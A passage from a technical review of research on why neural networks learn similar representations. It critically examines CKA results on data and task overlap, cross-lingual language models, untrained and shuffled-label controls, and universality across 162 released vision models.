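Pairs of networks that shared no pictures still learned the same classes from the same collection. In a second set of experiments, Li and colleagues varied the number of classes that the two networks had in common, which they call task overlap because they count each class as a task. But networks that share a class also share its pictures, so data overlap rises with task overlap, as Li and colleagues point out.

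We can still learn from the pairs with no shared classes by comparing them with the pairs from the first set that had no shared pictures. In both cases the two networks have no training pictures in common, but the pairs from the first set learned the same classes, while the pairs with no shared classes learned different ones. The next table makes this comparison on MNIST and SVHN, which stay the same throughout, using the values of the fitted lines at zero overlap.

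| Training collection | Probe set | Same classes, no shared pictures | No shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| TinyImageNet | MNIST | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.70 | 0.58 |

CKA is lower in every row when the classes differ. For CIFAR-100, it drops by 0.26 on MNIST and 0.18 on SVHN. Removing shared pictures while keeping the classes lowers it by only 0.07 and 0.10 on the same probe sets, so having the same classes seems to matter more than having the same pictures. This comparison is rough, because scores on the digit collections vary a lot between seeds, and the TinyImageNet networks in the two sets of experiments had different training settings. Changing the classes also changes both the subject matter of the pictures and the required labels, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

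When Li and colleagues used test pictures from the training collection instead, the results did not follow this trend. For CIFAR-100, CKA fell by 0.11 as the class overlap went from zero to complete. They say that it also fell for TinyImageNet, but their fitted line is nearly flat, with a slope of +0.01. They base their explanation on drawings made with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In these drawings, the representations of pairs with 80 percent overlap spread more widely than those of pairs with 20 percent. But CKA doesn't change when a representation expands evenly, and t-SNE doesn't preserve scale, so the wider spread doesn't explain why CKA would fall.

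A change in the probe set is a better explanation. In the two cases that Li and colleagues illustrate, the test pictures came only from classes that both networks had learned. Judging from the design, each network learned 50 of the 100 classes, so the probe set covered 10 classes at 20 percent overlap and 40 at 80 percent. CKA was about 0.75 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. More classes mean more relations between classes on which two networks can differ. When the probe set was MNIST or SVHN, which stayed the same at every overlap, CKA rose by 0.29 and 0.24 respectively. The exception is therefore probably due to the changing probe set, and is not good evidence that sharing classes makes networks less alike.

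Li and colleagues trained language models on up to three corpora each, from a range that included stories, computer code, textbooks and web text, and varied how many corpora two models shared. On text from corpora that neither model had learned from, CKA rose from 0.58 with no shared corpus to 1.00 with all corpora shared. On text from corpora that only one model had learned from, the fitted line reaches 1.03, above the maximum possible score of 1, so these lines are only rough summaries.

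The 0.58 is lower than the 0.78 or 0.79 that two models trained on separate blocks of Shakespeare reached on text from other sources. This again suggests that two samples from one source produce more similarity than two different sources. But the models with no corpus in common still showed considerable similarity, even though one might have learned from stories and the other from code.

### The same images with different labels

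To separate tasks from data, Li and colleagues used ColorShapeDigit800K, their collection of images that each combine one of 8 shapes, one of 10 digits and one of 10 colors. Both networks in a pair are trained on the same images, so only the labels can differ. At the lowest level of overlap, one ResNet-18 classifies the shape and the other classifies the digit. At the middle level, each classifies two attributes, one of which they share. At the highest level, both classify all three.

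CKA rises steeply with the level, with the fitted line going from 0.01 at the lowest level to 0.33 in the middle and 0.65 at the top ($R^2 = 0.84$). All of the networks reached at least 98.5 percent accuracy on their tasks.

The most important result is at the lowest level, where the two networks have the same training images, architecture and kind of loss, yet represent those images in almost unrelated ways. So shared samples, a shared distribution and a shared architecture are not sufficient for convergence, even together. But the images are artificial in that the shape gives no information about the digit. In photographs, attributes tend to be correlated, so learning one usually means learning something about the others.

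It is less clear why CKA rises. Li and colleagues credit the shared task, but the networks' goals also become broader as they become more similar. The number of classes rises from 8 and 10 at the lowest level to 80 or 100 in the middle and 800 at the top.

A simple model shows what shared goals could do without any help from breadth. Suppose that a network stores each attribute it has to name in separate units and stores nothing else, that every attribute contributes equally to the variation, and that the attributes are independent. Then only shared attributes contribute to the numerator of CKA. If the networks name $n_A$ and $n_B$ attributes and have $m$ of them in common,

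$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}$$

| Attributes the two networks name | Classes | CKA in the simple model | CKA on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape; digit | 8; 10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Two each, one in common | 80 or 100 each | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| All three; all three | 800; 800 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Shape; shape | 8; 8 | 1 | no such pair |

The model predicts the pattern correctly, though the measured scores in the middle and at the top are only about two thirds of the predicted ones. In the model, CKA depends only on the fraction of the attributes that the networks share, not on breadth. So shared goals could explain the whole rise, but so could breadth alone, because the levels have the same order under both explanations.

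The pair in the last row would separate the two accounts, because two networks that both learn only the shape have identical but very narrow goals. Their CKA should be about as high as at the top level if shared goals are what matters, and stay low if breadth is. Li and colleagues did not train such a pair. The opposite test, with two networks whose goals are broad but don't overlap, is impossible with this collection because two networks that each name two of the three attributes must share at least one.

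Hermann and Lampinen (2020, *What shapes feature representations?*) come close to making the missing comparison. They also used artificial images that vary in features such as shape and texture, trained each network to classify a single feature, and compared the networks by representational similarity analysis (RSA). Networks trained on the same feature were the most similar. This favors shared objectives as the explanation and suggests that even a narrow objective can make networks alike.

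However, two networks trained on texture were much less alike than two trained on shape. Hermann and Lampinen also show that RSA can even be negative between two networks that compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. So a shared narrow goal makes networks more alike than different narrow goals do, but some goals leave a lot of freedom in how to represent the input. Neither study tests whether broader goals would remove this freedom.

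### Why the mutual-information figures do not rank the causes

Li and colleagues also compare the strength of these effects using mutual information, which here measures how much one learns about a pair's CKA from knowing its overlap. They report 0.360 for shared items, 0.566 for shared labels on identical images, and 0.747 when both items and tasks overlap. They conclude that the combination has the strongest effect.

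These figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that tasks matter more than data. The figure for tasks comes only from ResNets trained on ColorShapeDigit800K, where the overlap has three levels, and the lowest and highest are extreme. The figure for data is an average over ResNets, autoencoders and language models trained on ordinary pictures and text, and the autoencoders' similarity is already at its maximum when they share no data. Different datasets or levels of overlap could change which factor appears to matter more.

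Mutual information is also a poor measure of the size of an effect. If CKA is always 0.50 at one level and always 0.51 at another, the level determines the CKA exactly, so the mutual information is as high as two levels allow, although the effect is tiny. If CKA rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on average but varies so much that the scores at the two levels overlap, the mutual information is lower. It also doesn't depend on the direction of the effect, so the drop in CKA for CIFAR-100 would count toward the 0.747 just as a rise would.

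Vu, Li and colleagues made more cautious claims in a later version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, presented at a 2026 conference. This version covers more kinds of model, including large language models and diffusion models, and describes overlap in data and tasks as "positively associated" with similarity in many settings. The evidence is clear for classifiers and weaker for models that generate text. They also found that the more alike two vision models were, the more often an image altered to fool one also fooled the other.

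### Models trained in different languages

Two halves of CIFAR-100 differ only in their pictures, and even two different sets of its classes come from one collection with one style. Text in different languages can be separated much more completely, because the documents, writers and vocabulary can all differ. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared language models that were each trained on only one language.

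Most of their experiments used Goldfish, a family of small models that have the same architecture and were trained on similar amounts of text. They took models for nine languages, gave each pair sentences that were translations of one another, and averaged the activations over each sentence, with more weight on later words. In the last layer, the average CKA over all 36 language pairs was 0.78. When they shuffled the sentences of one language so they no longer matched their translations, the average fell to 0.17. They obtained similar results with three other collections of translated sentences.

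*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) also reports a shared structure in the embeddings of three BERT models, trained on English, Chinese and French. BERT models learn to fill in missing words, so this kind of similarity isn't limited to models that predict the next word.

The Goldfish models share a design, but Zhou and colleagues also tested five larger models from different research groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Each has roughly a billion parameters. CKA between the models averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences, and ranged from 0.61 for Chinese and Polish to 0.84 for English and Portuguese. The training data overlap less here than in any other experiment in this section. Zhou and colleagues say the models share only the objective of modeling text, which is slightly overstated because all five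 are also transformers.

Two models with a high CKA could still disagree about finer distinctions, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether one model's representations could substitute for another's. For each pair of Goldfish models, they used about 4,000 translated sentences to find the rotation that best maps one model's representations onto the other's. When they applied this rotation to about a thousand new sentences, the nearest representation in the other language belonged to the correct translation 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without the rotation.

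More flexible mappings, which could also stretch the representation, were worse at finding translations, at about 81 percent. Roeder and colleagues' identifiability theorem allows networks with identical outputs to differ by any amount of stretching. The theorem can't explain how alike these models are, because a rotation alone relates them well even though they don't have the same possible outputs.

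In another experiment, the researchers gave the German model a sentence about the capital of one country. At the country's name, they replaced the German model's activations with rotated activations from the English model, which was reading about a different country. This made the second country's capital a more probable answer in 85 percent of cases. Activations from the German model itself had this effect in 98 percent of cases, and random activations in about 50 percent. For the other four target languages, the rotated activations had this effect in at least 66 percent of cases.

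Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the model's prediction, but their measure counts any increase in the probability of the new answer. They also chose a separate starting layer for the replacement in each language, in a way that favors the rotation. Even so, the German model could use information from a network that had never learned German.

Similarity increased with the amount of training text, from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language, the direction the linear theory predicts for separate samples. It also depended on the languages. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and across the 36 pairs it had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the difference in syntax. Some of the similarity probably comes from the structure of the languages, since grammar should matter much less if the models had converged only because their texts describe the same world. Speakers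 of related languages may also write about more of the same things, which would be closer to a shared distribution than to shared world structure.

The agreement is weaker for single words. Zhou and colleagues compared the representations of words that are translations of each other and found a CKA of 0.38, against 0.03 after shuffling. *Double Trouble* (2026) also finds that the training language affects the details of the representations. It covers 40 models, some trained only on English and the others on English and one of eight further languages. After aligning the models' English token embeddings, it measures where English concepts fall along contrasts such as red versus white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language shifted the concepts more than changing the random seed did. The bilingual models had both different data and more to learn, so either could have caused the shift.

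The training texts in different languages may also share content. Zhou and colleagues checked the Goldfish training texts for foreign material and found at most 0.1 percent English in the non-English corpora. But this check only identifies the language of a text, so it would miss a German translation of an English article. If such translations are common, models in different languages have partly learned from the same content. The check also didn't cover the training data of the five larger models.

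Shuffling the sentences is also a limited control because it removes more than the match in meaning. A sentence and its translation tend to be similar in length and to contain the same names and numbers, and shuffling breaks those matches too. Length alone could not identify the right translation among a thousand sentences, but it could raise CKA, possibly even in untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights look more alike than trained ones. Measuring how much of the 0.78 comes from learning would require giving the same translated sentences to untrained models, and Zhou and colleagues do not report such a test.

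## Similarity before or without learning the task

The models trained on different languages had the same kind of objective but very little text in common. Researchers can also do the reverse by keeping the inputs the same and weakening or removing the objective. If networks are alike before they learn their task, or become alike without a task to learn, that similarity doesn't depend on the task.

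### Alignment within the first epoch

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained four convolutional network designs, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16 and VGG19, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained copies of each design from different random starting weights, then compared the networks layer by layer, both within the same design and between designs.

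The study compared each pair of layers by finding the matrix that best converts one network's activations into the other's, then measuring how well the converted activations correlated with the real ones. It used three families of measure, which differ in the matrices they allow. Linear regression allows any matrix, so it tests whether one layer's activations predict the other's. Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections, so it tests whether the two arrangements of inputs have the same shape. Permutation only pairs up units, so it tests whether individual units respond alike. A variant called soft matching handles layers of different widths.

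Alignment was highest in the first layers and fell with depth on all three measures. Linear regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes, so a rotation accounts for most of the correspondence, as Zhou and colleagues found for language models.

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked Procrustes alignment over the first ten epochs (passes through the training set). In the deeper layers, nearly all of the eventual alignment appeared within the first epoch, while accuracy kept rising for much longer. The first layers were already well aligned before training and barely changed. They conclude that shared input statistics, architecture and early training dynamics drive most of the similarity. They present this as evidence against the view that networks become alike because only a few solutions perform well. Huh and colleagues' argument about many tasks also rests on that view.

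But a network can learn much of the task in one epoch, during which it sees every labeled picture once. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020), a small ResNet reached 55 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one epoch. Chance is 10 percent and the final accuracy was 91.5 percent, so the network had already made more than half of its eventual progress. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as showing that representations reorganize before any substantive task learning.

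Kapoor and colleagues tried to rule out the task as the cause by comparing early versions of a network with a fully trained one, and found that the early versions also became similar to it within the first epoch. The later epochs therefore matter little for the score, but the task may still matter a lot. A network may learn the coarse part of its task, such as separating animals from vehicles, in the first epoch, and these large differences may dominate the correlation. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures might miss later changes and that they did not establish when in the first epoch the alignment appears.

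Their test with unfamiliar images is also ambiguous. They showed the ImageNet networks 17 altered sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with inverted colors or added noise. The early layers of two networks stayed about as aligned as on ordinary photographs, but the deeper layers became less aligned, especially on the sets that the networks classified less accurately. We would expect this whether deep layers align because the networks solve the same task or because they learned the statistics of the same photographs, since the altered pictures have different statistics.

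Three kinds of control can help identify what makes networks alike. Untrained networks show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the probe set. Training without labels shows whether similarity depends on labels. Shuffling the labels keeps the pictures, the loss function and the number of pictures per class, but breaks the link between each picture and its label. If networks trained on shuffled labels became just as alike, their similarity would not require a learnable task.

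### Untrained networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative untrained control in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They used 50 dimensions per model to summarize how each of 162 trained vision models arranges 22,248 pictures of objects. One dimension might have high values for food and another for round things. Their universality score measures how well a dimension reappears in other models, from about 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. They repeated the analysis with randomly initialized versions of all 79 distinct architectures, always using the layer before the output.

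| Comparison | Mean universality |
|---|---|
| Trained models with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained models with one another | 0.223 |
| Untrained models with trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |

Untrained models are about as similar to one another as trained models are, but they are hardly similar to the trained models at all. Training therefore seems to replace one shared structure with another. Architecture and image statistics explain very little of what the trained models share in this layer, though we might conclude that they explain all of it if we compared only the first two rows.

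*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) compares networks with their own untrained versions and finds that the CKA between a network's first layer before and after training can be nearly 1, even when the network has learned to fit its training data perfectly. It also cites Hermann and Lampinen's finding that trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled networks trained on another task. Learning different tasks can evidently move networks away from a common starting point in different directions.

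CKA can hide this change. When Cui and colleagues corrected for the raw inputs, the first-layer CKA of their two random ResNets fell from 0.99 to 0.43.

The correction works less well in deeper layers. Cui and colleagues compared 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet. All 50 pairs were significantly more alike than random networks in the first of eight blocks of layers, but almost none were in the last four, even after the correction. Deep random networks may have a high CKA simply because they compress all inputs into a few directions, so this result doesn't mean that the trained networks had learned nothing in common.

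### How architecture makes random networks agree

Consider a layer of $p$ units with random weights $w_1,\dots,w_p$ and a nonlinear step $\sigma$. The similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ in this layer is an average over the units:

$$\hat K(x,x')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\sigma(w_k\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x')$$

In a randomly initialized layer, each unit's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. The similarity between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ can be measured by multiplying each unit's responses to them and averaging over all units. As the layer gets wider, this average approaches its expected value $K(x,x')$, which depends on the inputs and the architecture but not on the particular weights. Two wide random networks with the same architecture therefore have nearly the same table of similarities, although no unit in one corresponds to any unit in the other. With 100 times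 as many units, the random error in each entry is about ten times smaller.

CKA compares these tables after centering them. Its numerator, $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$, equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. If both tables approach $K$, CKA approaches 1.

The argument extends to deeper layers because, in the limit of infinite width, each layer's table is a fixed function of the previous layer's table, and therefore of the inputs (*Flexible Infinite-Width Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2024). *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2016) develops this correspondence between random networks and fixed similarity functions in general form. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) puts the error for the whole table of $n$ inputs on the order of $n/\sqrt p$, so a larger probe set needs wider layers.

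For fully connected layers with ReLU, normally distributed weights and inputs of equal length, there is a simple formula. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, the cosine of the angle between their representations in the next layer is

$$\cos\theta'=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Two perpendicular inputs start with a cosine of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The inputs move closer together, but pairs that start closer remain closer. A very wide random network of this type therefore ranks pairs of pictures by similarity in exactly the same order as a direct comparison of their pixels, and two such untrained networks have an RSA of 1.

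A convolutional network compares small patches and combines the results, so its $K$ can rank pictures differently than a comparison of raw pixels would. Networks with similar wiring should have similar versions of $K$, which would explain why Mahner and colleagues' untrained models have similar representations.

Architecture can also influence which individual units match after training. Kapoor and colleagues found that randomly rotating one network's activations usually lowered the permutation score. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, scores across layers ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. One explanation they give is that ReLU activations are never negative, and only rotations that reorder the units are guaranteed to keep them that way. Vision transformers, which use a different nonlinearity, showed no such drop.

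### Training without labels or with meaningless ones

Kapoor and colleagues also trained two ResNet-50s without labels, using Momentum Contrast (MoCo), which trains a network to match two altered versions of the same photograph. Most of the alignment again appeared in the first epoch, so class labels are not necessary for early alignment. But the two networks still shared a demanding objective, because telling every photograph apart from the others requires far more distinctions than sorting them into 1,000 classes.

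Frankle and colleagues tested whether the changes in early training depend on labels, although they didn't measure similarity between networks. They looked for the point in training after which a network can lose most of its connections and still learn well. Networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 reached this point after about 1.25 epochs. Networks trained to recognize how far a picture was rotated, which needs no class labels, took 40 epochs. Networks trained on random labels did not reach it, and more than ten epochs of that training made them worse. The pictures alone can therefore produce this early change, but true labels make it much faster.

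The most direct shuffled-label control is in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018). They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with randomly permuted ones, until both groups fitted their training images almost perfectly. They compared the networks using a weighted form of canonical correlation. In the early layers, networks with true labels were as similar to each other as networks with permuted labels were. In the later layers, the networks with true labels were substantially more alike, though still far from identical.

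The five networks in the second group were trained on the same pictures with the same random labels, yet they were no more similar to one another than to the networks with true labels. Under the linear theory, students trained on the same sample reach the same solution however noisy the labels are, but large nonlinear networks can evidently memorize the same labels in many different ways. A shared objective, meaning the same loss and targets, is therefore not enough to make late layers similar. It also seems to matter that the labels follow a rule the network can learn from the pictures.

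*Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) gives similar evidence by mapping the paths of 20 training runs of small fully connected networks. Unlike the paths with true labels, those with shuffled labels never met and often ended at isolated points. The method follows whole runs, so it doesn't show which layers differ.

However, networks trained on shuffled labels still learn from the pictures, as Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) show in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* Their weights align with the main directions in which the pictures vary, which can make later training on other data faster, while their later layers specialize in the random labels. The similarity of early layers in Morcos and colleagues' second group may therefore be partly learned from the pictures.

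Training on random labels can also make a network less like a normally trained one than it was before training. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) measures how well networks separate quantities in a picture. Networks trained on fully shuffled labels did this worse than untrained networks. Separation improved as the share of shuffled labels fell, and networks trained on true labels did better than untrained ones. The low similarity of late layers under random labels may therefore partly reflect the effects of memorization. If so, comparing true labels with shuffled ones could exaggerate what the true task contributes.

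### The same controls in comparisons with the brain

Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, used both controls, an untrained network and one trained on random labels. They used RSA to compare eight-layer convolutional networks with the brain activity of 15 people looking at 118 pictures. The untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a network trained to recognize objects did, but it was a worse match for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area involved in recognizing objects. The network trained on random labels matched both areas less well than the object-trained network did, so it also matched V1 less well than the untrained network.

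They also tested whether deeper layers matched later brain signals. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.35 for the object network and 0.01 for the network trained on random labels. In the untrained network, deeper layers matched earlier signals.

Newer studies disagree about whether training makes networks less similar to V1. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation with V1 of 0.09 to 0.10 before training and about 0.02 after standard training. But *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) traces its untrained network's advantage to testing with larger images than those used in training. At the training size, the trained network scored 0.046 and the untrained one 0.045, so training may not affect the match with V1.

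Mahner and colleagues found that trained models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques. The correlation between universality and prediction of IT activity was 0.74 among trained models but only 0.06 among untrained ones, so training clearly matters for IT. Universality predicted agreement with human similarity judgments even among untrained models (0.67), although these models performed barely above chance on the judgments.

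### What to subtract before crediting an objective

Untrained networks are already similar in their first layers, and shuffling the labels makes no difference there, so little of that similarity can be attributed to a particular task. A study that averages over all layers, or reports the best match among them, can therefore attribute similarity to the objective when it comes from the architecture and the probe set alone.

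In late layers, subtracting the untrained networks' similarity score from the trained networks' score would give a negative number for Mahner and colleagues' models, even though trained networks have different things in common than untrained ones do. It would be better to remove from each trained network's table of similarities whatever an untrained network of the same design can predict, and then compare what remains. Cui and colleagues similarly remove what the pixels predict.

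The other two controls give rough limits on how much the labels contribute to similarity. The difference in similarity between training on true labels and on shuffled ones probably overstates this contribution, because memorizing random labels can make networks less alike. The difference between training with and without labels measures only what labels add beyond another objective, so it may understate how much having some objective matters. The networks in all these experiments also learned from the same collection of pictures, so the similarity that depends on true labels could still be specific to that collection.

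## Comparing released vision models one factor at a time

Research groups have released hundreds of vision models with different architectures, objectives and training collections, and anyone can run them on the same pictures. To study one factor, researchers can pick models that differ in that factor and are otherwise as alike as possible. This costs far less than training new networks, and it covers the models that people use. But nobody built these models for this comparison, so the matched groups are often small and the models in them rarely match exactly on the other factors.

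Mahner and colleagues, who also ran the comparison with untrained networks described above, made an unusually broad comparison of this kind.

### What recurs across 162 models

Their 22,248 pictures show 1,854 kinds of object, with 12 photographs of each. For each of the 162 models, they converted the distances between representations in the layer before the output into similarities between 0 and 1. They then searched for 50 lists of non-negative numbers that reproduce these similarities as closely as possible:

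$$S_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{50}W_{ik}W_{jk}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$, and $W_{ik}$ is the loading of picture $i$ on dimension $k$. $S_{ij}$ is high if both pictures have high loadings on some of the same dimensions.

To compare two models, Mahner and colleagues paired each dimension of one with a different dimension of the other so that total agreement was as high as possible. They measured agreement by the squared cosine between the two dimensions' lists of loadings, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement that remains when the pictures are shuffled.

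The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores from almost 0 to 0.54. Even a perfectly shared dimension would probably score below 1, because repeating the analysis on the same model from a different random start gives slightly different dimensions. The median agreement between such repeats was 0.84, and the highest universality score is 64 percent of that.

That percentage may understate how much the models share, because the ceiling doesn't allow for differences between two training runs of the same network. A ceiling based on retrained networks would probably be lower. But the average score of 0.196 is less than a quarter of the current ceiling, so most dimensions are shared weakly or by only some of the models.

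The widely shared dimensions mostly concern kinds of object. Mahner and colleagues asked people what the 64 pictures with the highest loadings on each dimension had in common. For 80 percent of the most universal dimensions, the pictures shared a concept, sometimes together with a visual property such as color. People found no clear common property for 4 percent of the most universal dimensions, compared with 78 percent of the least universal.

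But a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to its own model's similarities (the median within-model correlation was 0.08). So a model's idiosyncratic dimensions shape its representation about as much as the shared ones do.

Average universality also fell with depth, from 0.377 near the input to 0.349 halfway through and 0.196 in the layer before the output. These scores have slightly different meanings, because each layer was compared only with layers at the same depth, but the decline agrees with what Kapoor and colleagues found.

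### The controlled contrasts

Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's 50 scores and compared the averages between groups of models. In the next table, ω² estimates the share of the variation between models that the grouping explains, and Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The p-values include a correction for multiple comparisons.

| Factor that differs | Models compared | What they have in common | Result |
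|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers, 3 hybrids | ImageNet-1K classification | ω² = 0.07, p = 0.33 |
| Task | 23 ResNet-50s from Taskonomy, in four groups of tasks | Architecture and training images | ω² = 0.60, p < 0.001 |
| Self-supervised objective | 10 ResNet-50s, contrastive or not | Architecture and ImageNet photographs | g = 1.76, p = 0.065 |
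| Use of captions | 9 vision transformers trained with SimCLR, CLIP or both | Training collection | ω² = 0.38, p = 0.43 |
| Size of the training collection | 6 models trained on ImageNet-1K, 6 on ImageNet-21K | Matched architecture families | g = −0.18, p > 0.99 |
| Web collection | 7 CLIP models | Architecture and objective | Scores vary less than in random sets of seven, p = 0.009 |

ImageNet-1K is the ImageNet collection described above, and ImageNet-21K is a larger one with about 21,000 classes. MLP-Mixers are networks built from fully connected layers. Self-supervised models learn without labels, and SimCLR does so in much the same way as MoCo. CLIP models learn to match pictures with their captions.

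The only clear difference between groups is in Taskonomy, a collection of networks that learned different tasks from the same images. Mahner and colleagues analyzed 25 of them but left out two that were the only members of their groups. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes were the most universal, followed by those trained on 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. Among individual networks, the one trained to classify objects was the most universal, and the one trained to remove noise from pictures was the least.

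Because the images and the architecture are the same, this ranking isolates the effect of the task much better than most comparisons of released models. It is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that networks trained on the same images can represent them very differently if their labels differ. Taskonomy uses photographs, so the effect also occurs outside artificial images with independent attributes.

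However, the ranking depends on the models used for comparison. About half of the 162 models learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so a network trained to classify objects has an objective similar to many of theirs, while a denoising network has few counterparts. If most of the models had learned to estimate depth, the 3D networks might have ranked highest. The ranking is good evidence that the task affects which models a network resembles, but not that semantic tasks lead to a more universal representation regardless of the models used for comparison.

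All the Taskonomy networks also scored low. Their group averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, while the median for all 162 models was 0.22. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the training tasks. But the group trained to classify objects and scenes, a common kind of task among the other models, also averaged about half the overall median.

The training images probably explain part of the low scores. Taskonomy consists of photographs of building interiors, which contain few of the animals, foods and vehicles in the probe set. The low scores could therefore reflect narrow tasks, narrow images or both. Comparing Taskonomy networks with each other can't separate these causes, because they all learned from the same images.

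### Weaknesses of the null results

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor among architecture, objective and training data accounts for universality. This is a reasonable summary of the table if it means that no factor fully explains universality, but it does not show that these factors have no effect.

In the May 2026 version of their study, Mahner and colleagues report that they specified five contrasts in advance and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The correction makes false positives less likely but real effects easier to miss, which is a disadvantage when the conclusion is that a factor doesn't matter. Without it, the p-values are about 0.07 for architecture, 0.013 for the self-supervised objective and 0.09 for captions.

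Not all the estimated effects are small. Contrastive models were more universal than the other self-supervised models by 1.76 standard deviations, a very large difference. The use of captions explained an estimated 38 percent of the variation, with CLIP models scoring lowest, but there were only nine models. Both comparisons have too little data to establish an effect or rule one out.

The comparison of ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-21K gives an estimate close to zero. But with six models in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for g runs from roughly −1.3 to 1.0, so the true difference could be a standard deviation in either direction. ImageNet-21K also includes ImageNet-1K, so the two groups learned from many of the same photographs.

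The result for architecture is stronger because it is based on 64 models. Its confidence interval for ω² runs from −0.02 to 0.29, which rules out a dominant effect but allows a moderate one.

A more basic problem is that universality measures how much a model resembles all the others on average, not which ones it resembles. Suppose 80 convolutional networks and 80 transformers were compared, with an agreement of 0.4 between any two models of the same type and 0 between models of different types. Every model would have a universality of about 0.2, so the contrast would show no effect of architecture, even though architecture determined all of the similarity.

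The real set has 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. With such unequal groups, clustering this extreme would give the convolutional networks clearly higher scores, so it probably isn't present. Weaker clustering could still go unnoticed. When Mahner and colleagues recalculated universality using only models from other architecture classes, the new scores correlated at 0.83 with the original ones. Much the same models therefore remain the most universal, but all the scores could have fallen without lowering the correlation. The size of any fall would measure more directly how much similarity depends on a shared architecture.

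### Web collections and narrower training data

The seven CLIP models seem to offer the best test of training data, because each learned from a different web dataset. Their universality scores were closer together than those of seven models picked at random. But models picked at random also differ in architecture, objective and size, so we would expect the CLIP models to have closer scores even if the training data mattered a lot.

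The collections also aren't independent, since most are selections from Common Crawl and probably have some pictures in common. Even where the pictures differ, the collections share a distribution, with the same kinds of websites, photographers and subjects. The result suggests that the exact selection of web pictures has little effect on a model's average universality, but it doesn't show what would happen if the models learned from different kinds of pictures.

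Mahner and colleagues made a small comparison of that sort with four self-supervised networks that have the same architecture and objective:

| Training images | Universality |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.056 |
| Scenes | 0.086 |
| Varied objects (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| Varied objects (ImageNet-1K) | 0.106 |

The network trained on faces scored about half as high as those trained on varied objects. The comparison includes only one network per collection, and the collections differ in size as well as subject. The probe set also shows objects, which favors networks trained on objects. Still, the training images seem to matter more when they differ in kind than when they are different selections from the web.

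### Accuracy and size

Universality was unrelated to a model's ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation of −0.04 across 101 models) and to its number of parameters (correlation of 0.08 across all 162). This looks like evidence against Huh and colleagues' prediction that models converge as they become larger and more capable.

The two claims don't directly conflict, because Huh and colleagues predict that strong models will resemble one another, while universality measures resemblance to strong and weak models alike. If the strong models became more like one another and less like the weak ones, their average resemblance to the whole set might not change. Calculating universality among only the most accurate models would be a better test of the prediction.

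### Macaque recordings and human judgments

Mahner and colleagues suggest that if architecture, objective and data don't fully explain the shared dimensions, the dimensions may reflect the visual world itself. Animals' brains have adapted to the same world, so the shared dimensions should match brain activity better than the idiosyncratic ones do.

Their main test is the correlation of 0.74 reported above, between a model's universality and how well it predicts activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The recordings came from two macaques that had viewed the same pictures. The correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.76, after they adjusted for how strongly each model groups pictures by category. Within models, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted IT activity better than the other half.

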